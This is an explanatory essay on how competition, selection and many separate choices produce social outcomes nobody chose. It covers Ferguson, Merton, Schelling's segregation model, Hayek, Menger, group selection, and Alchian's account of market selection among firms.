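# How competition and selection produce outcomes that no one chose

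## What does it mean that no one chose an outcome?

Many of the conditions people live under began without anyone choosing them, including the grammar of English, the level of house prices in a city and the depletion of a fishing ground. Social scientists explain such outcomes by how many separate choices combine. Sometimes the choices add up. Sometimes competitors who follow one practice outlast those who follow another, or people copy one another until a practice becomes too hard to abandon. Philosophers and economists have argued over these explanations since the eighteenth century, and researchers now apply them to software that trades shares, sets prices and screens job applicants.

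The Scottish thinker Adam Ferguson gave the classic statement of the idea in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), where he wrote that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". In his telling, the first man to claim a field and leave it to his heirs did not see that he was laying the foundation of civil law, and the first to follow a leader did not see that he was setting an example of permanent subordination, under which greedy men would one day seize his goods. Ferguson also distrusted the legends of great lawgivers at Rome and Sparta, because people readily credit a founder with customs that were probably already in use.

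The economist Friedrich Hayek later shortened Ferguson's words, and Heath (2014), in *Ferguson and the Unintended Emergence of Social Order*, describes Hayek's version as a motto for beneficial outcomes that nobody designed. In his own sentence, Ferguson did not claim that such outcomes are beneficial, and his example of subordination is grim. The modern term "spontaneous order" is also best understood neutrally, as any stable social pattern that arises from many people's actions without anyone designing it.

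### Unintended, unforeseen, beyond anyone's power

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton asked why people fail to foresee some results of their actions. His 1936 article on the unanticipated consequences of purposive action dealt mainly with organised action, such as a law that has a stated aim and produces something else. Econlib's encyclopedia entry *Unintended Consequences* lists the article's five sources of such consequences, of which ignorance and error are the most pervasive. The third is the "imperious immediacy of interest": someone wants the intended result so badly that he does not consider the others. Mica (2015), in *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, also lists basic values and public predictions. Basic values can keep people from considering other results in much the same way, and public predictions can change the behaviour they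 describe, as when a forecast of traffic jams keeps enough drivers at home to prevent them.

In his later work Merton used "unintended" and "unanticipated" as synonyms, and most writers have followed him, but the difference matters. An outcome is unintended if nobody acted in order to bring it about, and unforeseen if nobody expected it. A third question is whether any single party could have prevented it by acting differently. An outcome that nobody foresaw must also be unintended, but otherwise the answer to one of these questions doesn't determine the answers to the others. A doctor who prescribes a drug foresees the side effects without intending them, and could avoid them by not prescribing. The philosopher Randall Curren (1987), in *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered*, describes a trader in a competitive market who foresees exactly where the price of beets is going but has no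 power to move it. On his test, a result counts as undesigned unless the same person or organised group had the foresight, the power and the will to bring it about.

Whether anyone chose an outcome also depends on who could have prevented it. In China's official statistics for 2010, 118 boys were born for every 100 girls. Households that wanted a son under the one-child policy produced that ratio one birth at a time, and no single household could have changed it noticeably. The government could have. According to Susan Greenhalgh's 2008 study of the policy, its makers expected a shortage of girls and went ahead.

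Emma Tieffenbach (2013), in *Invisible-hand explanations*, goes further and drops the requirement that the result be unintended. Drivers keep to the right because each expects the others to do so. Each wants a common side of the road and acts to get one, but they don't need a legislator or a meeting to settle on it. She argues that the distinction depends on whether people act individually, each with their own aim, or jointly, as a "we" with a shared plan. This is a better criterion than whether people are ignorant of the outcome, because competitors often foresee it. A firm that cuts its price may know that its rivals will follow and that all of them will earn less.

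### Schelling's checkerboard

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1971) studied how far a collective result can depart from what individuals want. He worked by hand, with counters on a board, and told readers they could repeat the exercise with a roll of pennies, a roll of nickels and a large sheet of paper.

Schelling's board has 13 rows and 16 columns, 208 squares in all. He scattered 138 counters over it at random, stars and zeros in about equal numbers, and left the other squares empty so that there was room to move. Each counter stands for a person, whose neighbourhood is the eight squares around his own. Each person wants at least half of his neighbours to be of his own kind. If fewer than half are, he moves to the nearest empty square where at least half would be.

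In the random starting arrangement, 53 per cent of the average zero's neighbours were zeros, and 46 per cent of the average star's were stars. Twenty-five stars and 18 zeros were dissatisfied, and Schelling moved them in turn. When a star moved, the stars around its old square lost a like neighbour, and any zeros around its new square gained an unlike one. Some people who had been content then fell below their threshold and moved too. Schelling continued until nobody wished to move. By then five-sixths of the average zero's neighbours were zeros, and four-fifths of the average star's were stars. The number of people with no unlike neighbours had risen from 13 to 54, about 40 per cent of the population. When he started again from the same board and moved the counters in a different order, that share came to two-thirds.

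Nobody's preferences required this outcome. If stars and zeros had alternated like a checkerboard, everyone would have had an even mix and been satisfied, but their separate moves produced a different pattern.

The amount of segregation depends heavily on the size of the demand, though. When Schelling lowered the demand from one-half to about one-third, the separation was slight, with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for every unlike one, compared with four or more at one-half. Segregation rose steeply as the demand increased from about 35 to 50 per cent, so his result does not show that any mild preference will divide a city. Unequal numbers increase segregation. Where stars outnumbered zeros two to one, a demand of about one-third was enough to take the zeros from one like neighbour for every two unlike ones to two like neighbours for every unlike one.

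In another run of Schelling's model, people had no preference about the other kind and only wanted three of their own kind among the eight squares around them. Just over 75 per cent of neighbours were still of the same kind. Schelling concluded that we usually cannot infer people's motives from the pattern they form, and this conclusion has held up better than any particular number from the model.

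The model has little value as a history of segregation. Schelling left out organised discrimination and sorting by income, and he allowed that individual choice might deserve only third place among the causes of segregation in the United States. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an online research note, praises the model's beauty but denies that it has anything to do with how American racial segregation arose. American Scientist (2013) reported that for years nobody knew whether the process must always settle down, until two groups of computer scientists began to prove results about a version close to the original. The model does show that a stark pattern can arise without anyone wanting it, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that someone did.

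It also shows why such a pattern lasts. Once two groups live completely apart and neither will accept being a tiny minority, a mixed area can form only if several people move together, because no one will move first.

### When each does best and all do worse

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, has terms for this. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each party, in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. Schelling's final board is a Nash equilibrium because nobody on it wants to move. An *externality* is a harm or benefit that an action brings to someone other than the person who takes it. Every move on the board has externalities for the mover's old and new neighbours.

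Neither term implies that anything has gone wrong. Driving on the right is a Nash equilibrium, and a good one. For an example of a bad outcome, suppose two factories share a lake and both need clean water. A filter costs its owner 3 and brings each factory a benefit of 2. In each cell, the first number is the first factory's gain and the second number is the second factory's.

| | Second factory filters | Second factory does not |
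|---|---|---|
| **First factory filters** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **First factory does not** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the second factory filters, the first gets 1 by filtering and 2 by not filtering. If the second does not filter, the first gets −1 by filtering and 0 by not filtering. Not filtering is therefore its *dominant strategy*, a choice that is best for a party whatever the others do. The second factory faces the same payoffs, so neither filters and both get 0, although both would have got 1 if both had filtered. This is a *social dilemma*, a situation in which each party's best choice leads to a result that is worse for all of them than one they could have reached together. The externality causes this, because a filter's owner pays its full cost of 3 but receives only 2 of the 4 in benefits it produces.

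Both managers may know the whole table. They foresee the dirty lake and don't want it, but neither factory can do better by acting alone. Garrett Hardin's overgrazed commons is the famous version of this problem with many parties.

Schelling's board is harder to classify. If people care only about their threshold, everyone on the final board is content and there is no dilemma. If they would also have liked some neighbours unlike themselves, many of them have lost something. In a simpler version that Schelling ran along a line, 30 of the 70 people ended up with no unlike neighbours. Whether an unchosen result is bad depends on what the people in it want, which can't be inferred from the pattern alone.

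### Two ways to explain a pattern

A payoff table can show why an outcome is stable, but not how people reached it. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit distinguished two kinds of explanation in *Invisible-hand explanations* (1978), a paper named after Adam Smith's metaphor for market coordination.

An *aggregate* explanation starts with individuals who have their own aims and no plan for the whole, and it follows their actions stage by stage until the pattern appears. Schelling's model was her most fully worked example. Tieffenbach uses an older one, John Millar's eighteenth-century account of the end of slavery. As conquest brought in more slaves, their owners had to house them further away and could not watch them closely. Coercion grew expensive. Owner after owner found it cheaper to pay for work, and slavery ended without anyone having set out to end it. (This is Millar's conjecture;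 as an example it needs only to be coherent.)

A *functional-evolutionary* explanation starts with an existing practice and identifies what it contributes to the society that has it. The practice helps the society thrive, which in turn sustains the practice. Ullmann-Margalit thought that aggregate and functional-evolutionary explanations complement each other, since the first explain how a pattern emerged and the second explain why it persists.

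Social scientists have long offered explanations of the second sort. *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science* cites Durkheim's claim that the division of labour exists to promote social solidarity. The social theorist Jon Elster objected that a practice's benefits don't explain why it persists unless some mechanism links the two. Without one, the explanation "postulates a purpose without a purposive actor". Merton had suggested that Hopi rain ceremonies, which do not bring rain, persist because they strengthen group identity. But if no dancer takes part for that reason, and nothing weeds out groups with weaker ceremonies, any added cohesion is only a side effect. Merton's account of the American political machine is better because it supplies a mechanism. The boss hands out help and privileges, the recipients repay him with support, and both sides have a reason to carry on.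 Hull (1997), in *What's Wrong with Invisible-Hand Explanations?*, likewise treats the character of the mechanism as the most important issue.

Curren revised both halves of the scheme. He argued that a history of how a pattern arose does not explain what keeps it going. To explain that, we need to know which groups take part, what each passes on to the others, and what incentive keeps enough people in each role. His example is handgun murder in the United States. Frightened people buy guns and hide them badly, burglars steal them, and criminals use the stolen guns, now untraceable, in further crimes that frighten more people into buying guns. Curren had only the word of New Orleans police for part of this account and had not seen the studies, so the example is only an illustration. It is still useful because the cycle sustains itself without benefiting society.

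Curren raised three doubts about functional-evolutionary explanations. The practice being explained may not benefit society. If it does, it may have begun by serving some other purpose. And it may never have had rivals to defeat. The rain dance, for example, may not have won out over other ceremonies that bound the group less well. Curren concluded that appealing to evolution adds nothing to the explanation, since each surviving practice can be explained by either an aggregate account or somebody's design.

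That last step goes too far, because the failure of firms without cheap methods can explain why those methods are common in an industry even when it doesn't explain how any one firm came by them. His doubts are more useful as a list of things to check before appealing to selection.

Political arguments are another reason to check which model an explanation uses. Ullmann-Margalit (1997), in *The Invisible Hand And The Cunning Of Reason*, argued that conservatives' use of the invisible hand against liberals and planners comes from confusing the aggregate model with the evolutionary one. An aggregate account shows that an institution could arise without a planner. Only a successful evolutionary account would give any reason to think that the institution serves a purpose well, and that account needs its own evidence.

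### What selection requires

In institutions, *selection* happens when some practices become more common than others because those who use them grow or survive more. It requires three conditions, which Schurz calls variation, reproduction and selection in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Role of Mechanisms*. For firms and public bodies, the terms variation, retention and differential success fit better.

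Suppose grocers manage stock in different ways (variation), and each shop keeps its method from year to year and passes it on to new branches (retention). If shops with one method then expand while shops with another close (differential success), the first method spreads, even if no grocer knows why his shop is doing well. The process needs all three conditions. If every shop used the same method, there would be no differences to select among. If shops changed their methods at random, a method that worked one year would not be kept for the next. If profit depended on a shop's location and not its method, the mix of methods would drift by luck. The economist Armen Alchian built a theory of markets on this kind of process.

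None of the three conditions refers to the public good. In the lake example, when only one of two factories has a filter, the one without it is ahead by 2 to −1. If profits pay for growth, selection will spread the practice of going without a filter, even though both factories are worse off when neither has one.

The same concepts apply to *automated decision-making*, the use of software to make, or largely determine, decisions that a person in an institution used to make. This includes a program that sets air fares, and a credit score if the loan officer approves nearly every loan it recommends. It doesn't include a spreadsheet that the officer consults before deciding for herself. Each bank that buys a scoring system chooses it deliberately, but the pattern of lending across all those banks may be one that no one chose. Software can also change the conditions for selection. A program strengthens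 retention because it keeps a practice fixed and is easy to copy. When many institutions buy from the same supplier, their practices vary less, so competition has less to select from.

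## What did Hayek claim for unplanned order, and does the argument hold?

Friedrich Hayek defended unplanned order with two arguments that readers often treat as one. His argument about knowledge is that nobody can collect all the facts an economy depends on, but market prices let people respond to facts they don't know. His argument about rules is that customs and laws spread because the groups that follow them prosper. A reader can accept one argument and reject the other. The knowledge argument starts from a market that already has property and contracts, whose origins Hayek tried to explain with the rules argument.

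### Facts that no board can collect

In the 1940s economists were arguing over whether a central board could run an economy. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) granted that the task would be one of pure logic if the board knew what everyone wanted, what resources existed and what people could make with them. Economists had already worked out the conditions a solution must satisfy. But he argued that no board ever has those facts, because they exist only as scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces of knowledge held by many people.

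Hayek argued that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge but wouldn't know, as a shipper does, which tramp steamers are about to sail half empty, or which machine in a certain workshop is idle. Statistics can't supply this knowledge, because statisticians have to group items that differ in place or quality, and those differences may determine how someone should use them. The knowledge also goes out of date. Hayek held that economic problems arise only because circumstances change, so he wanted the person on the spot to decide.

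That person has a problem too, since he knows little beyond his own workshop. Hayek answered that such a person can ignore most of what happens elsewhere. He doesn't need to know why screws of one size have become scarce, only how much harder they are to get than the other things he could use.

Hayek used tin as his example. Suppose someone finds a new use for tin, or a source of supply disappears. A few people learn of this directly. If the cause is a new use, they move tin into it, and other people fill the resulting gap from other sources without knowing what caused it. Tin becomes more expensive for users further along the chain, who use less of it or switch to a substitute. The substitute then becomes scarcer, so its users look for substitutes too. Manufacturers whose products contain tin also adjust. Hardly any of these people know whether the change began with a new use or a lost supply,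 and they don't need to, because they should use less tin in either case.

Each trader sees only a small part of the market, but these parts overlap enough for information to spread without anyone having to survey the whole. If tin sells for much more in one port than in another, someone can profit by shipping it, which keeps the difference between local prices to about the cost of transport or less.

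Hayek called coordination through prices a marvel, but he made only limited claims for it. He wrote that people "move in the right direction", though their adjustments are probably never perfect. The mechanism works less well when prices are rigid, although sellers can still vary the other terms of a contract.

Hayek's argument has held up well as an objection to central planning, and faster computers do not obviously answer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* gives the example of a planner who knows only that people want wire and jewellery. Without prices, he cannot tell whether to make the wire from copper or platinum. A computer could process the facts about cost if it had them, but according to the encyclopedia some of those facts do not exist until buyers and sellers decide what to offer and accept. This goes further than Hayek did in 1945, when he allowed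 that a single mind with all the dispersed information might conceivably reach the market's solution, and is closer to what he argued two decades later.

### Competition as a way of finding out

In the tin example, everyone already knows what tin is and what it is good for. Hayek dropped that assumption in a 1968 lecture at Kiel, translated into English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002). He pointed out that nobody would hold a race or an examination if they knew the winner in advance. Economists who assumed that everyone knew all the relevant facts had therefore assumed away the reason for competition. In his view, people need competition to discover which things are worth making, how scarce they are and who can make them most cheaply.

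The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an imaginary example in which a manufacturer sells a limited supply of pens for treating severe allergic reactions at 100 dollars each. Scalpers buy them all and resell them for 200, then 300, then 400. The high price attracts other producers, one of whom finds a way to make the pens for 90 dollars and later for 80. No planner could have looked up the 80-dollar method at the start, because nobody had invented it. If the government had set a ceiling of 100 dollars, or a patent had kept rivals out, perhaps nobody would have looked for it.

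Discovery through competition is costly for people who guess wrong. Hayek accepted that its costs are considerable and that it works by disappointing some people's expectations. He also accepted that a market does not ensure that needs most people think important are met before trivial ones, and that each person's share depends partly on luck. He asked critics to compare the market with other methods people could actually use, not with an ideal that assumes full knowledge.

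Hayek's claim that competition discovers things no one knew beforehand is hard to check. If we don't know what there is to discover, we can't measure how much of it competition has found. Hayek accepted this. He said we can verify only that societies which rely on competition discover more than others do, and he thought the history of civilisation had confirmed it. That comparison is weak evidence, since those societies also differ in their laws, their schooling and much else. But he may have given up on testing too early. An economist can compare the prices and products of one industry before and after new firms gain the right to enter it, without knowing in advance what they will invent.

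In *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, Witt (2013) describes the case for free markets as a claim about both how markets use existing knowledge and how they create new knowledge. The two parts of the claim need separate evidence. A market might pass on news of a tin shortage well and still be a poor place to develop a new alloy, if rivals could copy the alloy without paying.

### How barter could lead to money

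The price system depends on money, and Carl Menger, Hayek's predecessor in the Austrian school of economics, had already explained how money could arise without a plan. In *On the Origins of Money*, Menger (1892) asked why people trade useful goods for small metal discs that seem useless. Plato, Aristotle and the Roman jurists had attributed this to law or general agreement. Menger replied that people would have remembered such a momentous decision, especially since it must have been made in many places, yet no reliable record of one exists.

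His account begins with barter. A wants what B owns, B wants what C owns, and C wants what A owns, so no two of them can make a swap that satisfies both. Goods differ in what Menger called *saleableness*, the ease with which an owner can sell them at any time for a normal price. A merchant who has just bought corn can resell it at once for only slightly less than he paid. The owner of an astronomical instrument will probably have to wait for a buyer or sell at a heavy loss.

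Suppose the owner of an astronomical instrument wants a coat, but the tailor has no interest in astronomy. If someone offers the owner corn for the instrument, he does well to accept it even if he has enough corn already, because the tailor is more likely to take corn. At first only a few shrewd traders see this, but others notice that they are doing well and copy them. Each person who begins to accept such a good makes it easier to sell, which gives the next person a better reason to accept it. Eventually the good becomes money, which people take only to pass on.

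Menger thought precious metals became money because people wanted them almost everywhere and never had enough of them. They were also durable, easy to divide and cheap to transport relative to their value. He argued that money emerged without governments, which later perfected it by minting coins whose weight and purity people could trust and by fixing exchange ratios where several kinds of money circulated.

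As history, this is mostly conjecture, though the lack of records is weak evidence either way because the events may be older than writing. Its great strength as an explanation is that every step benefits the person who takes it. The man who swaps his instrument for corn is closer to getting his coat even if nobody copies him. But the story doesn't show that the good that becomes money is the best one available, because a good that gets an early lead becomes easier to sell as a result.

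### Rules that spread with the groups that keep them

Hayek extended this thinking from money to morals and law. In the essay *The Results of Human Action but not of Human Design* (1967), whose title adapts Ferguson's phrase, he traced the faith in deliberate design to the ancient Greeks. They had divided everything into the natural and the artificial, which left no place for things that people produce without designing them.

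In his 1964 essay *Kinds of Order in Society*, Hayek distinguished an organisation, in which someone puts the parts in their places, from a spontaneous order, which forms when people follow common rules as they respond to their own circumstances. He compared a spontaneous order to a crystal. A chemist can create the conditions in which a crystal will form, and so control its general character, but can't put each molecule in its place. Similarly, lawmakers can change the rules but can't foresee what each person will do under them.

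Hayek explained most fully where the rules come from in the epilogue to *Law, Legislation and Liberty* and in his last book, *The Fatal Conceit* (1988). *F. A. Hayek's Thinking in the Light of Evolutionary Science* (Perote-Peña, 2025) sets out his model, which places the customs of a large society between the instincts that suited small bands of hunters and the rules that people work out by reasoning. Now and then some individuals broke with tradition, without understanding that their new way of behaving was better. It lasted because the groups that adopted it "prospered more than others and grew", while other people imitated it without knowing why it worked.

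Hayek's main examples of successful rules were private property and freedom of contract. In *Was Hayek Right About Group Selection After All?*, Zywicki (2000) reports that Hayek believed groups with these rules became richer and could support larger populations. Zywicki, who is sympathetic, concedes that Hayek never made clear whether such rules spread because outsiders adopted them or because the groups that had them conquered the outsiders.

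### Why would anyone keep a rule that costs them?

Menger's traders gain from each exchange, but a merchant does not gain from keeping his word to a stranger when he could break it and never see the man again. The economist Viktor Vanberg centred his critique, *Spontaneous Market Order and Social Rules* (1986), on this difficulty. In the passage that Zywicki quotes, Vanberg agrees that people in a group with good rules are better off than people in a group with worse ones. But he argues that within each group, those who follow a rule are worse off than those who enjoy its benefits without following it. Biologists had raised the same objection to *group selection*, the idea that a trait can spread because it helps a group even though it harms the individuals who have it.

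To see the difficulty, suppose there are two groups of 100 traders. Each honest trader loses 1 by being honest and produces benefits totalling 5, shared equally by everyone in his group. Each trader then trains a number of apprentices equal to his net gain. The apprentices behave as he did, and they replace the older generation.

| | Mostly honest group | Mostly dishonest group |
|---|---|---|
| Honest traders at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
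| Net gain of each honest trader | 3 | 0 |
| Net gain of each dishonest trader | 4 | 1 |
| Honest traders in the next generation | 240 of 320 | 0 of 80 |

Honest traders in the mostly honest group do better than anyone in the other group, as Hayek's theory requires. But within each group, dishonest traders do better than honest ones, so the share of honest traders falls from 80 to 75 per cent in the mostly honest group and from 20 per cent to zero in the other. Their share of the two groups combined still rises from 50 to 60 per cent, because the mostly honest group grows much faster.

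The rise doesn't last. Once the mostly dishonest group has no honest traders left, it produces no benefits, trains no apprentices and dies out. In the surviving group, the honest share falls again, to about 69 per cent, and keeps falling. Competition between groups can therefore preserve a rule that disadvantages its followers, but only if new groups with different habits keep forming or something restrains the people who break the rule.

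Zywicki replied that the outcome depends on the balance between these two forces, so no one can rule out group selection in advance. He drew on Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, who had revived the idea in biology. In his version, the rule must benefit the group enough and have some way to spread to other people, and the group must limit free riding.

Zywicki's most striking evidence comes from poultry breeding. Egg farmers used to breed from the hens that laid the most eggs, but some of those hens outproduced the rest only because they bullied them into laying less. When breeders instead bred from all the hens in the most productive cages, annual egg production rose by 160 per cent in six generations, the birds became less aggressive, and fewer of them died. Zywicki also pointed to business firms, which survive as teams even though each member would gain by shirking.

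These cases show that selection among groups can work, but in both of them somebody enforces the group's interest. A breeder decided which cages of hens would have descendants, and a firm's managers can dismiss a shirker. Vanberg had asked what enforces the group's interest in a society whose rules nobody designed. He returned to the question in *Cultural evolution, group selection and downward causation* (2019), where he argued that the explanatory power of group selection depends on a mechanism that turns a group's advantage into incentives for its members.

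Hayek's writings suggest two such mechanisms. In *Kinds of Order in Society* he wrote that people will disregard some useful rules, including the rules of law, unless others make them obey. In the later epilogue, as Perote-Peña notes, he stressed people's desire for the esteem of their fellows. A trader has his own reason to be honest if honesty earns him enough respect and business to outweigh what he loses by it.

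That would answer Vanberg, but it would leave Hayek's theory with less to explain. If honesty benefits the honest trader, we don't need group selection to explain his behaviour, and an account like Menger's would be enough. Group selection might still explain why one enforced rule became common and another did not. Groups can use shame or punishment to uphold harmful rules as well as useful ones, and groups with useful rules may outgrow the rest.

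Perote-Peña thinks recent science has vindicated Hayek. He cites experiments in which people behave generously towards strangers who cannot repay them, contrary to what a theory of pure self-interest predicts. The experiments make it easier to believe that rules can survive even when following them goes against a person's own interests. But they don't show that private property, or any other particular rule, spread because the groups that had it grew.

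### Does survival make a rule good?

Even if Hayek's theory had a working mechanism, it would show only that successful groups tend to have certain rules. Perote-Peña observes that Hayek always measured success by a group's reproduction. A rule that helped a group conquer its neighbours, or shift its burdens onto them, would pass that test as easily as one that made its members honest. Group selection can also harm society, and *The Evolution of Order and the Role of the Individual*, an essay on Hayek's theory, argues that people should evaluate proposed rules by reasoning to prevent that harm.

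Critics also worried about the theory's effect on political judgement. *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order* warns that a theorist who distrusts reason may end up accepting rules merely because tradition produced them. *The Current Evidence for Hayek's Cultural Group Selection Theory* (2010) quotes David Miller's blunter complaint that Hayek's theory left us with no better advice than to "wait and see". Hayek gave these critics some grounds when he wrote in the epilogue that imposing equality on a culture formed by group selection must stop its further evolution.

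Hayek's stated view of evolved rules was more careful than that. In 1945 he denied believing that the system best suited to modern civilisation had grown up by itself "by some miracle". He wrote that people had stumbled on the price system and were still far from making the best use of it. In *Kinds of Order in Society* he said that the pursuit of income produces some sort of order, but not necessarily a beneficial one. He thought lawmakers could deliberately improve the rules, although he expected more from slow, piecemeal experiment than from redesigning the whole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he never doubted the need for legislation alongside the common law, the rules that grow out of judges' decisions, but he complained that people overlook the unintended consequences of new statutes.

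So it is unfair to accuse Hayek of believing that whatever survives is best, and Whitman, among others, has defended him on this point in *Hayek contra Pangloss on Evolutionary Systems*. But if some inherited rules are bad, people need a way to identify them, and a rule's age doesn't show whether it is good. Hayek gave a better standard in the 1964 essay. Good laws let people know which resources are theirs to use and make them bear the consequences of using them. That standard applies equally to ancient rules and new legislation.

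*Hayek and the Forces of History* objects that Hayek applied his understanding of the market to the institutions that constrain it. People who can't choose a good outcome may still be able to design a good procedure. Markets and institutions also differ in the feedback they provide. A shopkeeper who stocks the wrong goods sees the loss in his accounts within months, whereas a country may keep a bad inheritance law for centuries without any comparable signal.

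### What the favourable result needs

Vanberg argued that there is no such thing as a "market as such". Every market has rules that restrict what its participants may do, and what it produces depends on those rules. Hayek's defenders give similar lists of the rules that matter. Sternberg (2025), in *Spontaneous Order*, says that the capitalist free market developed with well-defined and enforceable property rights, freedom of contract and exchange, the rule of law and a supportive moral code. She nevertheless concludes that government action is seldom necessary. Hayek was less sweeping, because he held that a spontaneous order needs an organisation to enforce its rules.

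The tin example shows why these conditions matter. Without property rights, a manufacturer has little reason to save tin, because anyone could take what he saved. A trader who fills a gap by ordering from a distant mine needs an enforceable contract so that he can rely on the owner to deliver. Unless prices are free to move and new suppliers are free to enter, people will not see the shortage or step in to relieve it.

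The price must also include the full cost. Suppose a tonne of tin costs 100 to mine and smelt, and fumes from the smelter do another 30 of damage to nearby crops. If the smelter's owner owes the farmers nothing, competition will push the price towards 100. A manufacturer who can get 110 worth of use from a tonne will buy it, even though the total cost to him and the farmers is 130. Thousands of other buyers will do the same. The price system still passes on information efficiently, but the information is wrong, so people use too much tin.

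The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore says that rising prosperity depends on law that makes people bear such external costs when they cause them. It also reports that Hayek seems to have come to doubt that legislators would provide such law, because they benefit from a statute while its costs are spread thinly across the whole population. The smelter shows how hard it can be to correct the law, since its owner saves 30 a tonne while the law stays unchanged, and each of the many farmers around him loses only a small part of that sum.

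## How can a market select winners when no firm is optimising?

A business that keeps losing money has to close, so firms face a test that Hayek's customs and laws largely escape. In 1950 most economists assumed that firms maximise profit. Alchian, in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that this assumption gives a manager no guidance when the future is uncertain. One new product might earn 10 on average but could lose 50, while another might earn 8 on average and never lose money. The manager can prefer one of these gambles, but he can't know which will earn more, because each has a range of possible results.

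Alchian therefore looked at firms' results and ignored their motives. A firm survives if it realises positive profits, whether by calculation, habit or luck. "Even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits," he wrote. A firm has to do better than its actual rivals, but it doesn't have to earn the largest possible profit, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is loafing.

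### Travellers and coin-tossers

In Alchian's main example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago, each on a road picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might praise their foresight. An economist who knows which road has petrol can predict where the traffic will be without knowing how the travellers think. If the petrol supply moves to another road, travellers stranded there can set off again, so the pattern of traffic changes although nobody has changed route.

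Alchian applied the same reasoning to wages. When wages rise, firms that happen to use less labour per unit of capital have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive. The industry's average ratio of labour to capital falls, even if no firm changes its own ratio and every businessman says so in a survey. Interviews with managers therefore can't settle whether economists are right about the industry.

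Selection still needs variation. If no traveller had taken the road with petrol, all of them would have been stranded. Alchian pointed out that how common a practice becomes depends on how likely someone is to try it as well as on how likely it is to survive, and he saw no reason to assume that people will try the best practices.

He also wanted to know how much long survival proves. He borrowed an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss no longer leads. After ten years, about a hundred of the million pairs would still be playing. If heirs took over the games, about a dozen would still be going after a thousand years. The number falls slowly because a pair's chance of still playing shrinks only with the square root of the number of tosses,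 so a game a hundred times as long leaves about a tenth as many pairs.

None of these players has any skill. By the same reasoning, a firm's hundredth anniversary is not evidence of good management unless we know how many firms started out and how large and risky their bets were. Alchian even suggested that the real world might have fewer old firms than luck alone would produce.

Alchian did not think that businessmen act at random. After showing what selection could do without any foresight, he added imitation and trial and error to his account. Managers who don't know what will work copy firms that have visibly done well, which is how conventional mark-ups and accounting ratios spread. Some copy badly and find something better by accident, so imitation also produces new practices. He had less faith in trial and error. He compared a manager to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks,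 which can climb to the top of its own rock but may have to go down before it can reach the top of the mound. If business conditions also change between one trial and the next, the manager can't tell whether his decision or the change produced the result.

This argument's biological language can hide its statistical basis. *One analogy can hide another* (Levallois, 2009) traces the argument to Alchian's work on military systems at the RAND Corporation and finds that its logic comes from statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that predicts how a gas behaves without following each molecule. Similarly, Alchian's economist predicts how the average firm will behave but may be wrong about any particular firm.

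### From surviving to maximising

In 1951 Stephen Enke made the stronger claim that, under active competition, only firms close to the best possible position will survive in the long run. Economists could then make predictions "as if each and every firm knew how to secure maximum long-run profits". Milton Friedman argued similarly in 1953 that natural selection helps to validate the assumption of profit maximisation, because a firm that acts consistently with it, for whatever reason, gains resources to expand, while other firms lose theirs. Blume and Easley (2007) quote both economists in their survey of the debate, *Market Competition and Selection*.

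This became known as the *market selection hypothesis*, the claim that competition removes firms or investors who do not act as if they were rational, so the survivors look rational. It goes well beyond what Alchian claimed. As Blume and Easley observe, if no firm maximises profit, the market cannot select a profit-maximising firm. Enke's version depends on a steady supply of better practices and enough time for each to replace the last.

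When survival depends on relative success, competition can also reward firms for harming their rivals. Schaffer showed in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that when firms have market power, a "spiteful" firm may outlast one that maximises profit. Suppose two firms each earn 10, and one could flood the market, cutting its own profit to 8 and its rival's to 5. A profit maximiser would refuse, but if the two are competing to survive, flooding the market helps the firm because it ends up 3 ahead of its rival.

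The economist Edith Penrose objected to the biological analogy. She argued that innovations make sense as people's attempts to do something, and that calling them chance mutations leaves them unexplained. According to *Why Were Biological Analogies in Economics "A Bad Thing"?* (Levallois, 2011), she also suspected such analogies of a conservative bias like that of social Darwinism. Her objection doesn't refute Alchian's argument about survivors, because a practice can spread through the growth of its users just as easily whether someone designed it or hit on it by accident. But it does show that his argument leaves out where new practices come from.

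Sidney Winter began to model selection among firms in the 1960s, and developed his account with Richard Nelson in a 1982 book. In one of their models, firms follow fixed decision rules and grow by reinvesting their earnings. All have access to the same technology, and prices never change. Profit maximisers grow fastest and eventually dominate, as Friedman expected. But Nelson and Winter saw that this result depended on the fixed prices. As some firms grow and others shrink, they argued, market conditions change, and the most profitable rule under the old conditions may not be the most profitable under the new ones. Tjalling Koopmans had already argued in 1957 that if selection is the reason for believing in profit maximisation, economists should model selection itself and not assume its result.

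### How long does selection take?

The simplest model of selection is the *replicator equation*. A practice's share of an industry next year is its share this year, times its own growth factor, divided by the average growth factor of the whole industry:

x′ = x · g / ḡ

Here x is the share of the industry's capital that uses the practice now, and x′ is the share next year. The growth factor g is 1.08 for a practice whose capital grows 8 per cent a year, and ḡ is the average growth factor, weighted by each practice's share. A practice's share rises whenever its capital grows faster than the average. Norman derives the same equation for investors' shares of consumption in a market where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to an investor's satisfaction (logarithmic utility).

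Suppose 1 per cent of an industry's capital uses a better practice and grows 8 per cent a year, while the rest grows 3 per cent. The average growth factor in the first year is 0.01 × 1.08 + 0.99 × 1.03, or 1.0305. The better practice's share of capital rises to 0.01 × 1.08 / 1.0305, or about 1.05 per cent.

The practice reaches half the industry when its capital equals everyone else's combined. The ratio of the two begins at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.08/1.03, or about 1.0485, each year. It has to become 99 times as large, which takes ln 99 / ln 1.0485, or about 97 years. A much bigger advantage shortens this time considerably.

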